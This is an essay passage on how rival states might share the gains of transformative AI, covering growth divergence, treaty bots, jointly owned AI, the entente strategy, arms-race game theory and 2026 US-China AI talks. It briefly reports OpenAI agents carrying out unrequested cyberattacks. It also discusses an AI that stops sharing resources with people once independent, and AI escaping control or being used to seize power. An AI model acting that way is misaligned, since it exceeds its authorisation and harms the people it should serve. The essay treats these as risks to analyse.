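Whether rivals face this problem depends partly on whether an early lead in AI lasts. The ratio between two economies stays the same if both grow at the same constant rate, but if growth keeps speeding up, whoever starts ahead pulls further ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example with two groups on the same accelerating path, one of which started slightly earlier. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the other's at one point and about 150 times as large when twice as much time has passed.

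Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a scenario in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, and neither trades with the other nor copies its technology. By the time the larger bloc's economy has grown a thousandfold, the smaller one's has only tripled, and the larger bloc produces 99.8 percent of world output. It reaches this share without using force, and the smaller bloc is still richer than before.

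Trade makes such an outcome harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country can yet make every essential product by itself, but a leader might accept slower growth for a while to become self-sufficient. Forethought suggests that this period might last only a few weeks if economies were by then growing extremely fast.

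Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries that are behind can often adopt inventions much faster than the leader can make them. The leader would also want to use its AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If American AI systems taught German workers to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading.

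A government that only wanted its people to be rich would have little reason to make that effort, since the sales would make them richer. It would also have to care about its share of world output, or fear what others would do with theirs. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* warns that secrets could also become much easier to keep. Once AI systems do the sensitive research, there may be no human employees left to leak it.

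### When a smaller share is dangerous

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether states care more about absolute gains (how much better off they become) or relative gains (how they do compared with others). Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) defended the realist view that states are reluctant to cooperate because no higher authority protects them from a partner that gains more and could later use its advantage against them. Critics replied that this concern matters most between two rivals and much less among many, because a state that rejects a profitable deal with one partner may fall behind all the others that accept. The United States and China are close to the two-rival case.

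Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than their preferences. A state that wants only to be rich and safe will worry about relative gains if a richer neighbour could profit from attacking it, and will stop worrying if an attack would be unprofitable. Suppose A gets 900 units and B gets 100. B is 200 times richer than before, but only as long as A can't take the 100 away.

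This matters for the argument about status because rivals can care about their relative position out of fear as well as pride. Safety could remove that fear. Until B is safe, it may reasonably refuse a share that would be ample if nobody could threaten B.

The resources that rivals divide may also be sources of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war. Computing power is similar, since it can produce both medicine and weapons. Powell explains that such concessions need not cause war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, because the sides can adjust as they go. The risk of war comes when one more concession shifts the balance suddenly, as when a state gains a mountain pass. If AI becomes far more dangerous once a developer has a certain amount of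 computing power, the last few chips below that threshold will be the hardest to share.

### Defences that hold against a richer rival

Drexler claims that defence can be made stable even when resources are very unequal, though he leaves the detailed case outside his article's scope. If he is right, the commitment problem largely disappears, because A could become a hundred times richer than B without gaining a better chance of conquering it. B would then have no reason to strike early.

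Fearon's $100 example shows how much this could help. If whichever side attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning, an attack is worth $55. Each side would need at least $55 to keep the peace, and $100 isn't enough for both. If the attacker's chance is only 30 percent, an attack is worth $10, and any split that gives each side more than $10 will hold.

Better technology won't necessarily favour the defender. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. They expect star systems to be easier to defend, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances, but rivals have to get through the next few decades first. Defence also has to be cheap enough for the poorer side to afford. If B has 5 percent of the world's resources and spends a fifth of them on defence,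 then defence must be at least thirty times cheaper than attack for B to withstand a rival that spends 30 percent of the world's resources on attack.

Building a defence can be dangerous too. A nuclear power with a reliable missile shield could strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. Both sides would be safer if they built their shields together, in small steps. Even then, a shield wouldn't stop A from claiming the resources of the Solar System or from outbidding B for energy and materials. B's existing territory would be secure, but its share of the expansion would still depend on A's promise to share.

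### Inspections and binding treaties

AI might let rivals share information without giving away their secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could send an AI delegate that has been given its military plans. The delegates would negotiate in private, report only the deal and erase everything else. Japan and Russia could have used such delegates in 1904, provided each trusted that the other's delegate had received accurate plans and that both delegates would erase them. A state that exaggerates to foreign diplomats could also exaggerate to its own delegate, so somebody would still have to check what the delegates were told.

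Knowing the facts won't help if the problem is commitment. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Likewise, an inspection that proves A is about to pull far ahead could persuade B to attack immediately. A then has a reason to hide its progress, even if it has no hostile plans. Inspections are therefore safest if the two sides have already agreed how to respond to a large lead, such as with a pause or a transfer of technology.

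MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots", AI systems that could verify and enforce an agreement between states. Two countries could also build a treaty's terms into their automated armies, in a way that each could check, so that neither would have to trust the other's future leaders.

Abundance makes such a treaty easier to enforce if B will accept a small share. Suppose A has logarithmic values and has promised B 10 percent of the total. A could gain that tenth by breaking its word, so a penalty of 10 percent of A's wealth would deter it if it were sure to be caught. If A had only an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be 19 percent. If A had promised B half the total, the penalties would have to be 50 percent and 75 percent, respectively.

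Someone still has to impose the penalty on a country that may by then be far stronger than everyone else. The treaty should therefore take effect before the gap opens, while B can still refuse to cooperate. Fearon's later article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* adds that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. Reliable enforcement could slow the negotiations, because each side has more reason to hold out for good terms if those terms will last forever.

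Permanent enforcement also conflicts with postponing decisions about values. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that permanently enforced agreements could continue after both sides regretted them. Rivals could reduce this risk by making only their shares and their promise not to attack binding, and by allowing the treaty to be changed only if both sides agree.

### An AI that belongs to both sides

Rivals could build one AI together instead of building separate systems and promising to restrain them. The shared AI would need instructions for weighing their different aims. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) show that if the two sides disagree about the facts, both can do better than they would if the AI gave each side's values a fixed weight, such as one half.

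Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Both therefore prefer the bet, although only one can win it.

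In general, the best joint policy multiplies each side's starting weight by the probability that side had assigned to what the AI later observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favour. If Alice is right about three independent predictions of this kind, the ratio becomes 729 to 1. If the two sides agree about the facts, the weights never change.

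Diminishing returns weaken this result but don't eliminate it. If Alice and Bob had logarithmic values, the robot would give the loser of the first bet a tenth of the cake, but only about a seven-hundredth after three losses. A government that expected slow growth could willingly sign such an agreement and then lose nearly all its influence because growth was fast. A religious movement could lose its influence because its prophecies failed, even though no observation had shown its values to be wrong.

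The losing side would then want to leave the agreement. Critch and Russell note that the benefits depend on both parties staying willing to uphold the contract after the AI has settled their bets. The theorem also assumes that each side knows what the other believes, which rivals have reasons to hide. The rivals could instead set a minimum weight for each side, such as 20 percent. Each would expect to gain less from its own predictions, but the loser would have more reason to stay.

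Joint ownership would also reduce the pressure to rush, since separate projects could compete at the expense of safety. But whoever controls the building that houses the machines may be able to seize them. Two countries could split the essential parts so that neither could run the system alone, though this would protect them only until one side could build a replacement.

### When one side no longer needs the other

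*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Aydin Mohseni, 2026) models an extreme shift in power, in which AI stops needing people. It tests the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because both gain from the relationship. Biologists call such a relationship mutualism.

The two parties divide one unit of resources. If people get enough to keep working, the AI is fully productive. Without their help, it can produce only a fraction of that output. Mohseni calls this fraction the AI's independence. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the share it would lose without them. If its independence is 70 percent, for example, it will give up at most 30 percent of the resources.

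Abundance can make the arrangement last longer. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people in the model need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI. The AI would be willing to give them that share until its independence reached 90 percent. If resources became a thousand times as productive, people would need only a thousandth, and the arrangement could last until 99.9 percent. These limits assume that keeping people at work takes no larger share. At full independence, the AI has no reason to share anything, however rich the world is.

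Once the AI no longer needs people, they could still have leverage by threatening to damage what it wants, but only if it would lose more from the damage than from giving them the share they need. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as the AI grows more capable, so this protection may also fade. People who foresee this could halt development while they still can, even though both sides would have gained from continuing under a promise the AI could keep.

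Mohseni's model also applies to rival groups of people. If AI remains a tool, whoever controls it is the stronger party. A government whose machines do all the work doesn't need another country's labour, and may not need its trade either. The weaker country could keep some leverage by controlling something essential, such as a step in making advanced chips. This works only if the stronger country can't buy the same thing elsewhere. When several identical suppliers compete, each gets no more than it would without a deal.

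The weaker party's remaining protection is the stronger party's concern for it. Mohseni finds that an AI with insatiable goals would leave people enough only if it cared almost entirely about them. A ruler whose wants level off would need much less goodwill. If the ruler has 1,000 units and values them logarithmically, giving away one unit lowers that value by about 0.001, compared with 0.69 for giving away half.

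Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI will become independent of people and harder for them to hurt. New kinds of human work could keep AI dependent on people. An AI or a government that no longer needed its neighbours might leave them alone if it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, but one with insatiable goals would want their land and energy too.

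## Is it better to win first and share afterwards?

A ruler with a thousand times today's wealth could make everyone else rich and barely notice the cost, so rivals might not need a treaty. The more trustworthy side could take the lead in AI, make itself safe, and give the others a generous share.

### The entente plan

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this plan in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition uses AI to gain military superiority, and it offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting this bargain than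 continuing to compete.

Abundance lets the winner compensate the loser with a smaller share of the total, and it makes any given share worth more. In the two-party model, suppose A wins everything. If the total has grown by half, A must give B a third of it to leave B as well off as before. If the total has grown a thousandfold, one two-thousandth is enough, and a gift of 10 percent makes B 200 times richer than before. That gift reduces A's gain on the logarithmic scale from about 7.6 to 7.5.

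Winners are sometimes generous. After the Second World War, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, roughly 5 percent of one year's American output. West Germany and Italy, recent enemies of the United States, received money. The Soviet Union could have taken part, but it refused and made its satellites refuse too.

But if A intends to share equally, it has no material reason to win, because it ends up with 500 units either way. If A would keep 60 percent, winning is worth only 0.18 more than an equal split, and A would need a 97 percent chance of success if failure would wreck the growth. The more generous A intends to be, the more its case for winning first depends on distrust of B.

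Distrust can be a good reason to try to win first. If B might break an agreement and take everything, leaving A with only its original 0.5, the agreement is also a gamble. If A would keep 60 percent, it should then try to win when its chance of winning is more than about 97 percent of the chance that the agreement would hold.

In 2026, Amodei expressed both this distrust and a growing worry about the speed of AI progress. In January, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

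The September essay proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps could overlap, and Amodei thinks the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown.

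In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The November essay calls for the United States to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". So the two countries would cooperate to avoid disasters but keep competing for the lead.

### Would the winner keep its word?

Making a promise more generous doesn't help much if the recipient will soon be too weak to enforce it. Suppose B can still sabotage A's project and wreck the growth for both. If A wins and breaks its promise, B will live under A's rule, which B considers as bad as an equal share is good.

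| Share A promises B | Chance of A keeping its word that B needs in order to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% |

Offering fifty times as much lowers the trust B needs by only 20 percentage points, so A would do better to make a modest promise believable.

A promise can lapse even between allies. In 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. Roosevelt died the following April. In 1946, Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the 1944 agreement. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built bombs of its own.

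A winner would have to keep its promise to share through many changes of leadership. If it has a 2 percent chance each year of getting a government that stops sharing for good, it has about a 36 percent chance of still sharing after fifty years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. That doubt applies to the side that hopes to win as well as to its rivals.

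The same problem arises with companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but it would also benefit from rules that preserved its lead.

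The plan could fail before anyone wins. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, warns that a state that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might take extreme measures. For example, it could explode nuclear weapons high above the sea near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse could destroy the electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly harming people. The attacker might hope that its rival would retaliate in the same way rather than bomb the attacker's cities.

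Supporters of the entente can answer that the threat of retaliation would deter such an attack, as it has deterred nuclear attacks so far. But deterrence is least effective against a government that expects to lose everything anyway. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

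Even a successful entente would settle some of the questions that rivals might want to postpone. The coalition offers its benefits in return for help in promoting democracy, which a party that believes in one-party rule would see as a demand to surrender. The offer resembles the deals in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues, in which material benefits made moral absolutists angrier.

A defender could reply that democracy is the best way to keep questions open, since citizens can criticise their government and vote it out. This is a strong reply for people inside the coalition, but everyone else would live with its decisions without a vote. And if the coalition's values got worse, nobody outside could resist its superior military.

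### The case for agreeing first

Drexler bases his alternative on the claim that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning. Experts disagree about what even present AI systems can do, and new methods keep reducing the computing power that developers need. States also know little about what their rivals know. For example, Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before the United States discovered them in 2023.

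Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) puts illustrative numbers on the choice between cooperation, which means building stable defences, and domination:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Both get 95 | A gets −100, B gets 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | A gets 100, B gets −100 | Each could get anything from −100 to 100 |

If both seek domination and one of them wins outright, A needs a 97.5 percent chance of winning to do as well as it would under mutual cooperation. But A still has a reason to seek domination, because if B cooperates, A gets 100 rather than 95, and if B seeks domination, even a 50 percent chance of winning is better than a certain loss. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Drexler thinks informed states would cooperate if they were confident in each other, but that requires something to stop either side from exploiting the other.

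Drexler relies on verification and on defences so extensive that neither side could break through. With these numbers, inspections wouldn't have to be very good. If cheating gains A only 5 points, and discovery leads to an even contest worth 0, any chance of discovery above 5 percent makes cheating a bad bet. But the numbers measure only material welfare, and Drexler admits they may understate the value of "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of reclaiming sacred land.

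Drexler doesn't expect states to cooperate without pressure. In "coercive cooperation", a state that sees a better outcome for both sides pushes its rival towards it. Drexler prefers to do this with warnings rather than threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish the other side, even if doing so also hurts the side making it, while a warning describes what would happen anyway. "If we both keep racing, either of us could be destroyed" is a warning. A rival may still hear it as a threat, especially if the proposed defences would protect the state giving the warning better than they would protect the rival.

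Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. They assume for the sake of argument that human-level AI is coming soon and would let whoever controls it dominate the world. On those assumptions, supporters of racing see another prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

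Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI systems could escape human control, or a group could use them to seize power. A rival could start a war to prevent its own defeat. Rapid change could set off a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, or competition could push people to gradually hand over power to AI. These risks depend on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

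We can add the danger to their example. Suppose any race has a 40 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 2.4, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so each side should hold back if the other does. But if both race, each still gets 1.2, while a side that holds back alone gets 0. Each side should therefore hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact values, but the example shows why their argument needs trust as well as danger.

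They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. A state can also influence its opponent's choice by offering cooperation or penalizing racing. And they doubt that the first state to build such an AI could dominate the others.

Agreeing first is still difficult if neither side can check what the other is doing. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to advanced AI and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. The case for agreeing first therefore depends on inspection tools that governments have not yet built.

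### A project that several countries run

MacAskill has argued for a group of countries building the most advanced AI together, as a middle option between an American victory and a treaty between separate projects. That would make it harder for one government to use the system to take control of the others. The winner's promise to share would also be easier to believe, because its partners would have votes and access from the start.

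In a 2025 Forethought note, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat as a model. This international organisation built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave Comsat, an American company, about 61 percent ownership. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced American control. The countries shared the technology early and postponed the final rules, as rivals in AI might.

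But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint AI project without China would similarly be a wider entente. It would protect America's partners from the United States, but China would still have the same reasons to race or attack. Including China would deal with that danger, but the members would disagree about far more.

A joint project could also concentrate power. Competing companies and countries can expose each other's abuses and offer people an alternative, and a single project would remove that check. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging the West's AI projects into one, largely for this reason. If one country had most of the votes or held the machines, its partners might have little power to enforce their rights in a crisis.

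MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one of the most important questions is how AI systems will behave when a person or group tries to seize power. A system that refused to help with a coup could give some protection to the weaker members of a joint project, or to the losers of a race. However, the members would first have to agree on what counts as an illegitimate seizure of power, and make sure that nobody could secretly retrain the system.

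### Preparing agreements before governments want them

Drexler doesn't expect governments to accept any of this yet. In the 2018 talk, he recommended preparing agreements through track-two diplomacy, unofficial talks in which scholars and former officials can explore ideas without committing their governments. Participants would start from assumptions that already sound plausible, such as very cheap solar power, rather than from energy on the scale of the Solar System. When a "hard shove from reality" discredited existing policies, governments would already have workable drafts and know that their rivals had seen them too.

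*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls this approach "strategic judo" because it uses the pressures of the situation instead of fighting them. In Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), unofficial talks develop options, and growing uncertainty then makes governments reconsider their plans. Next, the rivals build verified defences together, and finally they reach a stable balance in which their remaining conflicts no longer threaten anyone's survival. Drexler calls such a change of course a "late pivot" in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that defence contractors and military research institutions could use what they built and learned in the arms race for defence.

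Rivals are easier to persuade to pivot late than to halt immediately, since no general has to give up a weapons programme today. But a late pivot still means going through the early years of the race that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider so dangerous. It works only if the rivals are still fairly evenly matched when they are ready to pivot. By then, one side may be too far ahead to want an agreement, or an AI may be out of anyone's control.

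Events in 2026 partly fit this account. Amodei, who thought a slowdown made "little sense" in 2023, came to support one because of AI's growing role in its own development and the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon backed pacing too. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

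As Drexler predicted, people used existing ideas. Amodei's embedded evaluators follow the example of supervisors who work inside banks, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents that resembles the nuclear hotlines of the Cold War. But fear of accidents and attacks drove these changes, not the prospect of abundance. No government has taken up a draft agreement on how to divide a much larger world economy. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, so the shock hasn't persuaded everyone whose agreement would matter.

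### Offers to share the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to share part of any enormous future profits. Under its illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, but half of any profits above 10 percent. The expected cost of signing was low because a company would probably never have to pay, and nobody yet knew who would win. No leading AI company publicly signed such a clause in the next five years.

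In 2019, OpenAI promised to cap its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and to give anything above its caps to a non-profit. In October 2025, it dropped the caps and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rose enough. The stake is worth a great deal, but if profits ever became as large as those the Windfall Clause was designed for, the public would probably get far less than under the caps. A sceptic of winning first would expect a company to revise its promise as the possible winnings grew, as OpenAI did.

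Other plans depend on individuals or governments. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In 2025, the company published policy options that included taxes on AI use and national funds that would own stakes in AI. Such funds could spread wealth within a country, but they would give nothing to a rival country.

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to help developing countries, and the United States started a programme to export American AI to its partners. These offers to third countries may do a lot of good, but they are also part of a competition for allies. Neither government has publicly offered the other a fixed share of the wealth that AI may bring.

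The September 2026 summit in Washington produced more familiar economic deals. According to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the two sides continued work on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.

### Promises to avoid danger

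The summit achieved more on safety. According to the White House announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese announcement was worded almost identically. The countries also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their militaries. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs, but some analysts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

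China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi wanted China and the United States to draw on each other's strengths in AI and work together to prevent its misuse. Xi also said that people must keep AI under control.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. Voice of America reported the same month that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, so neither side could easily hold the other to it.

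Companies have taken some steps alone. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Lotz (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had also delayed training. Measures like these could make a race less dangerous, but a company or country can adopt all of them and still intend to win.

### Promises to leave values open

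Promises to tolerate the other side's values are rarer and vaguer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports Xi's remark that the two countries have different social systems and development paths, but that both peoples want a better life. This is close to the idea of postponing value conflicts, but Xi was speaking about the relationship in general, not about AI.

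The United States and China have postponed a deep conflict before. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, each set out its position on disputed questions, and both acknowledged essential differences in their social systems. The United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without settling the island's future. Postponing the dispute allowed the two governments to build a relationship that later made both countries much richer. The dispute didn't end, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Washington in 2026.

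In a similar text on AI, each side could promise not to use AI to overthrow the other's political system, and not to make permanent claims beyond the Solar System before an agreed date. The two governments could make both promises without agreeing about democracy, and the second would not require either country to give up anything it can use today. The first would be much harder to verify, and it would conflict with the entente's aim of using AI's benefits to promote democracy.
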